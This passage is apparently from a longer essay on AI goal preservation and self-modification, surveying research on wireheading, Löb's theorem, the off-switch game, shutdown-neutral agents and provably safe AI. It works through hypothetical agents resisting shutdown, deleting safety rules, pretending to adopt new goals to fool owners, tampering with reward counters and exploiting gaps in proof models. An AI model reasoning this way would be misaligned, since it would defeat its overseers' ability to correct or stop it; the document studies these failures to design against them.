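In his 2008 talk, Omohundro reasons that an agent can best maximise its utility function by continuing to maximise that function rather than another, so it would preserve its goal even without being attached to it. He regards self-modification as especially sensitive because its effects last for the rest of the agent's existence, whether the change is a faster algorithm that helps or a mistake that alters the goal and does damage. He therefore expects agents to study themselves closely before changing anything, and to write out their goals explicitly even if their designers left them implicit in a complicated algorithm.

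An agent also protects good goals from change. In Omohundro's example, an agent that loves books meets an arsonist who wants it to burn them. The agent will refuse the new goal if it can foresee that it would burn books as a result.

### Three ways to evaluate a future self

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found that this argument works only if the agent evaluates its future in a particular way. At each step in their model, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will use from then on. They illustrate the danger with a chess-playing agent that types its moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns the maximum value, 1.

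Suppose this agent has ten games left and gets a utility of 1 for each win. If it plays to win, it will win six. After the replacement it would have no reason to play well and would win none. The value it puts on the replacement depends on which utility function it uses to score the future games and whether it realises that its play will change.

| Type of agent | Scores future games by | Predicts its future moves from | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
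|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | either policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will have then | 6 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal with one that gives it the maximum score at every step. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is optimal for such an agent in every situation, because no plan can score higher. Afterwards, the agent may not care whether anybody switches it off. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to collect more utility, and people might find it very hard to shut down.

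The ignorant agent is indifferent to the replacement because it overlooks how the change would affect its own play. It may change its goal or damage its circuits by accident.

If the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, the agent provably keeps its goal. Every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. A policy that would choose a worse action after some observation the agent might really make has lower expected utility than the current policy, so an optimal agent would not adopt it. The same reasoning applies to each later policy. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as making itself faster, and can even adopt a policy that would behave badly in situations that never arise.

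Everitt and colleagues conclude that realistic agents do well by their original utility function. They admit that this is nearly a tautology, but the conditions it depends on are more informative. The agent must foresee how a modification will change its later choices, and it must judge the result by its present goal. A designer could build a very capable planner that meets only one of these conditions. The model also assumes that the agent already knows which actions will modify it, whereas a real machine would have to learn this, perhaps by making a modification that turns out badly.

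A realistic agent with a badly specified goal resists correction, as the chess robot did. It may also sabotage a plan to improve its goal gradually. Suppose the designers have arranged for the robot to play chess this year and adopt its owners' preferences next year. The robot's current goal also covers next year's games, and the update would lose some of them, so the robot disables it. An agent can also disable exploration, which means sometimes trying actions that look second-best in order to learn about them. Exploration usually lowers expected utility as the agent currently calculates it, so a realistic agent may remove it and never find out that its calculation was wrong.

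### False reward

An agent can also keep its goal unchanged and falsify the evidence of success. This is usually called *wireheading*, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the reward centre of their brains. The rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever and ignored food until they died.

Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, found only two historical examples of machines corrupting their own measure of success. Both come from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by changing its own rules. Eurisko rated each rule by how often it contributed to a good result. One rule earned a very high rating just by finding highly rated rules and adding itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. In the other case, Eurisko changed its standards one night so that making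 no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then did nothing until morning. To prevent such changes, Lenat moved the code that judged success to a place Eurisko could not modify.

Omohundro argues that a rational machine would work hard to avoid false reward. His chess robot keeps a count of its wins in memory and could change itself to just increase that count. If its utility is the number of games it wins, and it correctly understands what winning is, it would reject the change because it would win no extra games. Daniel Dewey, whom Yampolskiy quotes, extends this to sensors. An agent that tampers with its camera knows that the pictures no longer show what is happening, so they add nothing to its utility if its utility function is properly designed.

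Yampolskiy describes this as the consensus view but disputes it, because no agent can predict perfectly what a change to itself will do. An agent that is right 99% of the time will still get one in a hundred decisions about self-modification wrong. He reasons that a superintelligent machine, which makes trillions of decisions a second, would go astray as soon as it was turned on.

This overstates the problem, because few of those decisions would concern changing the goal. An agent that knew its error rate could also make fewer changes, test them on a copy, or keep a backup. An error could alter the goal in any direction, so the objection is better evidence for accidental drift than for wireheading. But small errors add up over many rewrites, which is the main reason for wanting proofs.

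Yampolskiy also suggests that an agent that fully understood its own design might conclude that its real aim is to fulfil goals in general, and then choose easier ones. A hedonistic agent would do this. A realistic chess robot that understood its design equally well would still judge an easier goal by how many chess games it would win if it adopted that goal.

Yampolskiy takes a different view in a later paper, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020). The paper argues that if a machine tampers with its own counter, its designers were wrong about its final goal, which was always a high number on the counter, and winning games was only a means to that. This account seems better. It makes false reward a case of the proxy mistake under premise 2, and it means that a machine that falsifies its counter is preserving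 its goal.

The theorem about realistic agents doesn't settle the practical question of whether designers can give a machine a goal about the world instead of a goal about a measurement. Everitt and colleagues note that it shows the agent won't rewrite its utility function, but doesn't rule out the agent altering the chess program to report wins that never happened. A machine that collects false reward could still do harm, because it might seek more and more memory to hold a larger number or try to get rid of anybody who could reset the counter.

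### Bargains that change a goal

A realistic agent will change its goal if the change itself better serves its current goal. Suppose the chess robot's owners will unplug it unless it accepts the penalty for theft as part of its goal. It would win no more games if it refused and 700 if it accepted, so it accepts. Omohundro expects defeated military systems to accept a partial change of goal rather than be destroyed, and very poor systems to accept payment for promoting a marketer's products.

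Miller and colleagues give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an agent would change its own utility function. The agent expects the change to lead to better results by its old utility function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

The first condition can hold even though the agent could keep its old goal and just adopt the new behaviour, because other agents may respond to the goal itself. Suppose the owners insist that the robot care about their welfare as much as about chess, and that it would win 600 games if it really changed. If it only pretended, it would win 1,000 games if the owners were fooled and none if they caught it. Pretending therefore wins an expected 1,000 × (1 − p) games, where p is the chance of being caught, so the robot really changes its goal only if p is above 40%.

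Threats can work the same way. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent might add a desire for revenge to its goal, even revenge that would do it more harm than good, and then show the new goal to potential attackers. If they believe it, they leave the agent alone, and it never has to take the harmful revenge.

A series of bargains can destroy an agent's original goal. In an example from Miller and colleagues, one machine values paperclips and another values thumbtacks. They form an alliance in which each changes its goal to value both equally. They then meet a powerful third machine that values thumbtacks, assigns negative value to paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, by their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks that peace would bring outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The first machine now assigns negative value to paperclips,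 although each change was an improvement by the goal it had at the time. It could have prevented this by adding a clause at the first change that ruled out any later change that would be a loss by its original goal.

These exceptions weaken premise 5 most while people still have power over the machine. Miller and colleagues point out that a machine much stronger than everyone else has no need to bargain, so the owners of the chess robot might get a mistake corrected early on but not later. Miller and colleagues also expect competition among many closely matched machines to push their goals towards whatever helps with survival and bargaining. That competition could remove a sound concern for people as well as the mistakes.

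### Goals that are costly to store or lose their meaning

A utility function takes up memory, and an agent may delete parts of it that it doesn't expect to use. Omohundro thinks this is unlikely to matter much, but the deleted parts could include safety constraints. Suppose the chess robot's goal contains a long table of penalties for injuring people in factories, and deleting the table would free enough memory to win 2 more games. The robot estimates a one in 1,000 chance that it will ever work in a factory. Without the table, it would do harm there that it now counts as equal to 500 lost games. The expected loss is 0.5 games, which is less than the 2 games gained, so the robot deletes the table. If it does end up in a factory, its goal will no longer include a penalty for injuring the workers.

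In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) sees a tension between an agent keeping its goal and improving its picture of the world, since a better picture may show that the goal refers to nothing. His example is a machine whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human consciousness and concludes that souls do not exist.

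An expected-utility agent whose utility is the number of souls sent to heaven might keep pursuing that goal after it comes to doubt that souls exist. If it still gives souls a probability of one in a million, its actions don't affect its utility in worlds without souls, so its choice depends only on the worlds with them. A plan that would send 1,000 more souls to heaven in those worlds has an expected utility 0.001 higher than the alternative, so the agent chooses it. But if the agent's new theory can't describe a world with souls, the agent needs a way to translate the old goal into new terms. "Soul" might become "pattern of activity in the brain", or it might be dropped. The old goal doesn't determine which translation is right, because it was written in terms that the new theory lacks.

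Correct constraints can fail in the same way. A machine with a rule against killing people might start to describe people as patterns of information, and decide that destroying a body is not killing if it has kept a copy of the brain.

Tegmark also thinks a machine that understood itself might find its goal banal and subvert it, as people subvert evolution's goal of reproduction by using contraceptives. But he explains that people were loyal only to the emotional preferences evolution gave them, so they have not abandoned a goal they once had. He also observes that people often change their goals as they grow wiser, which is better evidence, though only about agents without an explicit utility function.

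Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018) examines Tegmark's problem and three others. Häggström finds the four problems far from conclusive, but thinks they justify caution about any prediction based on the framework.

### Rewriting only with a proof

An agent could guard against accidental changes by requiring a proof for each one. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a theoretical agent that does this, the *Gödel machine*. It can rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. The Gödel machine is a realistic agent because it uses its current utility function to judge any change to that function.

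The case for proof rests on how errors accumulate. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the goal, the chance that the goal is ruined at some point in 5,000 rewrites is more than 99%. A proof has no such risk at each step. If its axioms are true, its conclusion is true, however many rewrites came before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, therefore looked for agents that could approve their successors by proof. The announcement of their paper adds that average scores on a set of tests are not good enough for changes that could cause a catastrophe. (The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent of 2025, relies on such tests instead of proofs.)

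A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. This proof protects the goal as written, including any omissions. If the utility function doesn't penalize theft, and stealing would increase utility, the machine can prove that it should rewrite itself to steal more effectively.

### Löb's theorem and trust in successors

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that the obvious design runs into a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let T be a logical theory that includes basic arithmetic, which is enough for it to represent statements about its own proofs. Löb's theorem is:

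If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

T can prove "If T proves P, then P" only if T already proves P. The proof of this result uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves L, then P." Kurt Gödel showed how to construct such sentences.

1. Suppose T proves L. T can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves L. Together with L, this gives P. So if T proves L, then T proves P, and T can follow this reasoning itself.
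2. By assumption, T proves "if T proves P, then P". Combining this with step 1, T proves "if T proves L, then P".
3. That sentence is L, so T proves L.
4. By step 1, T therefore proves P.

Suppose a robot acts only when it can prove in the theory T that the action is safe. It is trying to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same theory.

1. The robot reads the successor's code and proves that the successor will take an action b only if T proves "b is safe".
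2. To approve the successor, the robot has to show that b will in fact be safe. It needs the statement "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
3. The robot reasons in T, so T has to prove that statement.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves it only if T already proves that b is safe.

The robot must therefore prove separately that every action the successor might take is safe. This defeats the purpose of a successor that can find proofs the robot can't. The robot can't approve even an exact copy of itself on a faster computer without first proving that each of the copy's possible actions is safe.

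It would not help to extend T with the assumption that everything the extended theory proves is true. The extended theory would then prove "if this theory proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. A robot with that theory could prove that any action is safe, just as the hospital robot with contradictory rules could prove that any action is permitted.

One way around the obstacle is to use a sequence of theories, each of which adds the assumption that the theory below it proves only truths. A robot that starts with theory 100 can trust a successor that uses theory 99, which can trust one that uses theory 98. Each successor reasons with a weaker theory than the last, and after 100 successors the sequence runs out. Alternatively, the designers could permit the robot to build any successor that follows the same rule. This works if T is sound, but the robot relies on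 its designers' judgement instead of a proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical methods that avoid the obstacle for some logical agents, but regarded the underlying puzzle as only partly solved.

Critics questioned whether this research matters for real machines. One commenter on the announcement argued that there are so many possible designs for AI that work on any one of them will probably turn out to be irrelevant. The announcement compares the problem to chess. A description of perfect play with unlimited computing power is a long way from a working chess program, but someone who couldn't give even that description would be too confused to write the program. This is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't show that the obstacle will affect machines that never use proofs.

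### Trust without proof

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can be 99.9% confident that a successor's conclusions are true without claiming to have proved them. But this does not show that it will trust its successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches theorems that give conditions under which it will.

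An *updateless* agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. The simplest version picks a complete policy at the start, with a response to every possible observation. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If rewards depend only on behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

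Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has settled everything in advance never has to trust a later decision. A realistic agent must work out some choices as they arise, and it can't know beforehand exactly what a more capable successor will do. They therefore turn to a version that chooses one action at a time.

Such an agent may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and it forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it has an 80% chance of pressing red on the other occasion, red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2, so it presses red and probably ends up with $5. This agent would have a good reason to rewrite itself so that it always presses green.

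The theorem for agents of this kind must assume that such problems do not arise. It also assumes that each modification changes only one future response, and that the agent rates its later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what the choice was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They consider these assumptions too strong for a realistic theory. The result shows that an agent can trust its later choices without predicting them, but it applies to any utility function, including a mistaken one.

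### The five-and-ten problem

Proof can also mislead an agent about its own choices. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational action place the agent outside its environment, with a known function from its actions to their results. An agent that is part of the world has to reason about itself as one more object in it, and the five-and-ten problem shows how badly that reasoning can fail.

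An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program, which searches for a proof in T of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x dollars, and if I take the $10, I get y dollars". If the program finds such a proof with x larger than y, the agent takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This rule looks safe because the $10 bill is worth more.

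Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose T proves P. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, because 5 is more than 0.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10. In classical logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. Therefore, if T proves P, then P is true. T can follow this reasoning about the agent's program, so T proves "if T proves P, then P".
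5. By Löb's theorem, T proves P.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent's logic is sound. Its axioms are true, and so is P, because the agent doesn't take the $10. The fault lies in the decision rule, which relies on the "if" of logic rather than on what would happen if the agent acted differently.

An expected-utility agent has a related problem because its formula uses P(o | a), the probability of an outcome given an action. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, that action has probability zero, and the usual definition of conditional probability leaves P(o | a) undefined. The agent could take a random action 1% of the time, so that no action has probability zero and it learns what the $10 is worth. But this is a form of exploration, which a realistic agent may have reason to remove.

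One patch for the agent that uses proofs is a rule that it must immediately take any action it proves it won't take. The argument then fails at step 1, because T can no longer prove that finding a proof of P leads the agent to take the $5.

The problem can stop a sound constraint from working even if the constraint itself is unchanged. Suppose a hospital robot's goal correctly ranks asking the doctor above guessing a dose. If the robot uses the same kind of rule, with guessing in place of the $5 and asking in place of the $10, it can prove that asking would be worse. It then guesses, even though its goal is what its designers intended.

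### Which constraints survive a rewrite

Löb's obstacle tends to preserve a mistaken constraint, because an agent that can't approve a successor keeps its present program. Most of the other failures can destroy a sound constraint. A hedonistic agent discards its whole goal, an ignorant agent may damage its goal by accident, and an agent short of memory may delete a penalty it later needs.

Even a realistic agent that makes none of these errors protects only the constraints in its utility function. Suppose the designers instead gave the chess robot a hard rule, "never strike a person", and left people out of its goal. The robot expects to win 1,000 games with the rule and 1,010 without it. It can delete the rule without striking anyone, so the deletion breaks no rule and raises its expected utility. If the designers add "never delete this rule", the robot can still build a second machine without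 either rule.

A penalty for striking people would survive the rewrite, because it is part of the goal, although enough extra wins could still outweigh it.

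## Remedies that rely on doubt about the goal or on proof of safety

Under premise 5, an agent protects whatever goal it has, so its designers can't count on correcting a mistake later. One response is to leave the agent unsure of its goal, so that it has a reason to accept correction. Another is to prove, before switching the agent on, that it will keep certain constraints whatever its goal turns out to be.

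### Treating the written goal as evidence

Designers write a goal with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat the goal as evidence of what its designers want in those situations, not as a definition of what they want everywhere.

In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that walks to a target. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then comes to a field of lava. Alice's goal doesn't mention lava, so a robot that takes the goal literally may walk straight through.

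The alternative is for the robot to ask which true goals would have led Alice to write what she wrote. It assumes that designers tend to write goals that produce good behaviour in the environment they are thinking about:

P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here w\* is what Alice really wants, w̃ is the goal she wrote, and V is how well the behaviour that w̃ produces in her training environment scores under w\*. The number β is how skilled the robot thinks Alice is at writing goals. The robot can then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible w\* given w̃.

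Alice's training environment contained no lava, so she would have written the same goal whether she hated lava, liked it or had no opinion. The robot learns from her goal that she dislikes grass, but it stays as unsure about lava as it was before.

Doubt alone does not change what an expected-utility agent does. Suppose a robot can take a direct route across lava, worth 9 apart from the lava's effect, or a detour worth 6. It thinks crossing the lava is equally likely to add 5, add nothing or take away 5. These average to zero, so the direct route has an expected utility of 9 and the robot takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst of the goals it considers possible. The direct route is then worth 9 − 5 = 4, so the robot takes the detour.

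They tested this on simulated maps. When the robot could recognise each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector and saw only raw sensor readings, since lava produced readings unlike any from the training maps. It worked less well when a classifier first labelled every patch of ground as grass, dirt or target, because the robot then had to infer what Alice wanted from behaviour planned from those labels rather than the raw readings.

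The method would help with omissions in the chess robot's tests. If the designers had tested the robot only in places where it couldn't steal, it would be unsure what they thought of theft, and worst-case planning would lead it to avoid stealing. The designers wouldn't need the series of patches that failed to stop it from robbing people at cash machines. But if the robot had stolen unnoticed during the tests, the method would treat the theft as behaviour they wanted.

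Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as the lava. They suggest that the robot raise its doubts with the designer.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot would do better to ask a person before acting. The robot's goal is to maximise the person's utility, but it isn't sure what that utility is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off. Acting at once represents any way of bypassing the person, including disabling the off switch.

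Suppose a gardening robot is deciding whether to fell an old tree. There is a 0.8 probability that the tree is a nuisance to the owner, in which case felling it is worth +10. There is a 0.2 probability that the owner's grandmother planted it, in which case felling it is worth −20. Switching off is worth 0.

- If the robot fells the tree without asking, the expected utility is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
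- If it asks an owner who knows what the tree means to her, she allows the felling only when it is worth +10. The expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Asking is better because the owner stops the robot in exactly the cases where felling would be bad. In general, deferring to a person who always decides correctly is provably never worse than the robot's other options. It is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, even if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good.

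A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by deferring. If it is sure that felling is worth +10, asking first is worth at most 10, and less if the owner might refuse by mistake. The chess robot is in this position. Loosemore expected an intelligent machine to doubt its goal on its own, but in the off-switch game the designers have to build the doubt in.

People do make mistakes. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right. The expected utility of asking becomes

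0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

This is greater than 4 only when e is below one third. If the owner decides by tossing a coin, asking is worth 2, so the robot does better by felling the tree without asking. A press of the switch gives the robot a reason to stop only if it carries information about what the person wants. A power cut, for example, carries no such information.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The person allows an action of utility U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). A larger β (a different quantity from the β in Alice's case) means more random decisions. With β = 10, the owner wrongly saves the tree 27% of the time and wrongly lets it go 12% of the time. Asking is then worth about 5.4, so the robot still asks. With β = 20, asking is worth about 3.9, and the robot goes ahead.

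A robot should sometimes ignore its off switch. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to nursery school. The car has fairly good information about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related result for a robot that estimates people's utilities by machine learning. If the person is only partly rational, the robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about those utilities. A learning method that produces a single best estimate, without a measure of its uncertainty, is therefore dangerous even when the estimate is good.

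More doubt is not always better, because a robot that has no idea what people want can't find anything worth proposing. In the model, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Uncertainty beyond that strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from.

The game also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only by letting her decide. Suppose the gardening robot could learn just as much from the owner's old letters. It could then disable its switch, read the letters and fell the tree only if they showed that she disliked it. This would also be worth 8, so the robot would have no reason to prefer leaving the decision to her. Once it had learned everything it could, it would be nearly certain of its goal and would gain almost nothing from deferring. This does little harm if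 the robot has learned correctly, but if its way of learning contains a mistake, it may stop deferring just when people need to correct it.

### Misleading answers

The case for deferring to humans rests on the value of information. In 1967, I. J. Good proved that an expected-utility maximiser never expects to lose by learning something for free before it decides. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why a real AI might still not defer.

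The first is that the AI might not value learning. Good's proof requires an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its probabilities correctly. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes sometimes refuse free information, because it might mislead them. This makes it harder to combine the two proposals of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, since the robot in the first proposal avoided lava by planning for the worst case. Real machines also can't always do the computation that exact updating requires, and an agent with any doubt about its own updating will do best to refuse information in some situations.

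The second reason is that people's answers may not reflect their preferences. In Neth's example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. Rob thinks her utility for the hotel is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking has an expected utility of 40. If her answer is always right, she says yes with probability 0.9, and the hotel's average utility is then 45, so asking has an expected utility of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability e, the expected utility of asking is 40.5 − 41e, which is less than 40 once e is above about 1.2%.

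Rob gains only 0.5 by asking, so even rare wrong answers cancel the gain. The user might mishear the question, lie, or deceive herself about what she likes. The gardening robot could tolerate a much higher error rate because asking doubled its expected utility.

Suppose that her answers are wrong 2% of the time and that Rob can ask her but doesn't have to obey. After a "no", Rob puts the chance of an error at about 16%. She would lose 45 on average by missing a hotel she wanted, but only 5 by getting one she didn't want, so Rob books it anyway. An agent that learns from people's answers may therefore still act against them.

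If Rob's initial probabilities are sensible, the user does slightly better on average when Rob doesn't ask. The danger comes from an agent with badly wrong probabilities about something important. Neth discusses an AI whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI is confident enough that people won't mind, it may go ahead without asking. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, but Neth argues that specifying the right initial probabilities about those preferences may be just as hard.

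Even a person who makes no mistakes may lack information that the AI has. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an AI helps someone delete files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the AI knows which version the deletion code suits. A mismatch can crash the computer. If the AI always asks, the user has to approve or reject the code without knowing which version it suits. Both of them can therefore be best off if the AI sometimes acts without asking.

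For a self-improving agent, doubt about the goal has a clear advantage over a hard rule. The doubt is part of what the agent is trying to maximise, so a realistic agent has no reason to delete it when it rewrites itself. But for the same reason, it will preserve its rule for learning what people want, even if that rule is wrong.

### Agents that are neutral about how long they run

Another approach keeps the agent's goal and removes only its preference for running longer. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Such an agent might want to make as many paperclips as possible in a run of either ten or twenty minutes, without preferring one length to the other.

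Ordinary indifference between a short run and a long one would not be enough, because adding a single paperclip to the long run would make the agent prefer it. Thornley wants a preferential gap that no improvement to either option can close, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. When such an agent has to choose between runs of different lengths, it chooses at random.

This does not mean that it would also resist shutdown at random, because in the real world an agent hardly ever chooses a length outright. Instead, its actions change how likely each length is. Thornley compares this to being given a free ice cream whose flavour depends on the spin of a wheel. If you have no preference among the flavours, you won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel.

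In Thornley's main example, people want to shut down an agent that cares only about paperclips. If the agent resists, it loses one paperclip but is much more likely to keep running for longer.

| | Paperclips if it stops after step 1 | Paperclips if it stops after step 2 | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resists shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

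An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, because it expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 1.2 if it doesn't. The neutral agent compares the two actions at each length separately. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip whether it stops after step 1 or step 2, so it allows shutdown, even though its designers failed completely to give it a good goal. Thornley's proof requires that resisting leaves the agent worse off at one length or more, and better off at none.

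Thorstad compares this reasoning to the bad argument that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you don't pay. That argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley's answer to a similar comparison also applies here. The tax dodger would rather be free and poorer than in jail and richer, but the neutral agent has no preference between a long run with 2 paperclips and a short run with 1, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

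Everyone else bears the loss, as with the coins that the neutral agents in the grid worlds failed to collect. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a "safety tax" and doubts that it is worth accepting without better evidence that agents would resist shutdown when the result could be a catastrophe. The objection is strong for an agent with a good goal, but the designers of the paperclip agent want it to lose performance.

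Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained the grid-world agents by reducing the reward for repeating the same length of run. An agent plays the same small grid many times without being able to remember which lengths it chose before. The reward for a coin is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen the current length, i is the number of the current run, and k is how many lengths are available. The coin has value c, and m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by m removes the advantage that long runs have from containing more coins.

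Suppose λ is 0.9, each run can be long or short, and the agent has chosen a long run twice. On its third run, it multiplies its reward by 0.9 if it chooses long again and by about 1.11 if it chooses short. Since it can't remember its earlier choices, its best strategy is to choose at random each time.

On grids they had never seen, these agents collected a larger share of the coins available at the run length they chose than ordinarily trained agents did, by 11% with one training algorithm and 18% with another. This doesn't answer Thorstad, because the measure doesn't count the coins an agent misses by choosing a short run. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins would be closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness.

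A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, posted on LessWrong, reports tests on two small language models. Each of 500 prompts let the model make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score at every length. Training reduced the average probability that the model would do this from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. The change is encouraging because the prompts differed in kind from those used in training, but a fully neutral model would never have accepted the lower score. Training also made the Llama model less likely to affect its shutdown time when doing so would have improved its score at every length.

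Neutrality doesn't fully address the risks of self-improvement. In the discussion of that post, one of the researchers concedes that a neutral agent may build other agents if doing so helps it at every possible run length, and that neutrality alone doesn't guarantee those agents will be safe. The researcher adds that exact copies would also be neutral, and that the original agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice.

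### Fences and constraints an agent wants to keep

If a program is proven to obey a constraint, its goal seems irrelevant. In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, Omohundro (2013) proposes starting with constraints that engineers can state exactly. A system should run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably in specified conditions, and limit its self-improvement so that these constraints continue to hold. Together, these constraints would block the drive to acquire resources. As a fallback, the system would shut itself down if anything in its environment went outside narrow limits.

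Engineers prove such constraints by building a mathematical model of the hardware and programming language, then showing that the program can never violate the constraints when it runs in that model. Omohundro warns that the proof is only as reliable as the model. A system that would gain by breaking a constraint has a reason to look for situations in which the model is wrong.

Security researchers already know this problem. In one attack that Omohundro mentions, a program on one virtual machine recovered a decryption key from another virtual machine on the same computer. The two machines were supposed to be completely separate, but they shared a processor, and the program could work out the key from traces that the second machine left in the processor's cache. A proof of separation that did not model the cache would not have ruled out this attack.

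Omohundro therefore wants both a proof of safety and a goal that favors keeping the constraint. Without such a goal, the system will keep looking for ways around the constraint. The goal alone is also unsafe, because the system may fail to find actions that keep the constraint or may interpret it differently from its designers. The outside proof uses the designers' own model, so it doesn't depend on the system's interpretation.

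The proofs also have to cover every layer beneath the program. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how someone could alter a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code. The altered compiler would put a back door into Unix and copy the alteration into any new compiler it compiled. The source code of both Unix and the compiler would look clean, so a proof about the source code could be correct while the back door remained. Omohundro proposes starting from proof checkers, which are short enough for people to inspect, and using them to build trust in everything else.

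Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, calls the full plan the "Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy". Developers would build powerful systems in stages, with high confidence in their safety at each stage. The first systems would be provably safe but tightly limited, and would help people design less limited ones. Unlike in Good's intelligence explosion, developers would establish the safety of each stage before starting the next.

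### From scaffolding to guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro developed the idea in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argued that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people could use the work of an AI they didn't trust. The AI would write a program together with a proof that the program met a specification, and a simple checker would verify the proof. A correct checker would reject a false proof, however clever the AI was.

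*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues including Tegmark, Omohundro and Russell, describes an approach with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or that the probability of failure is below some limit. The British research agency ARIA committed £59 million to a programme on this approach.

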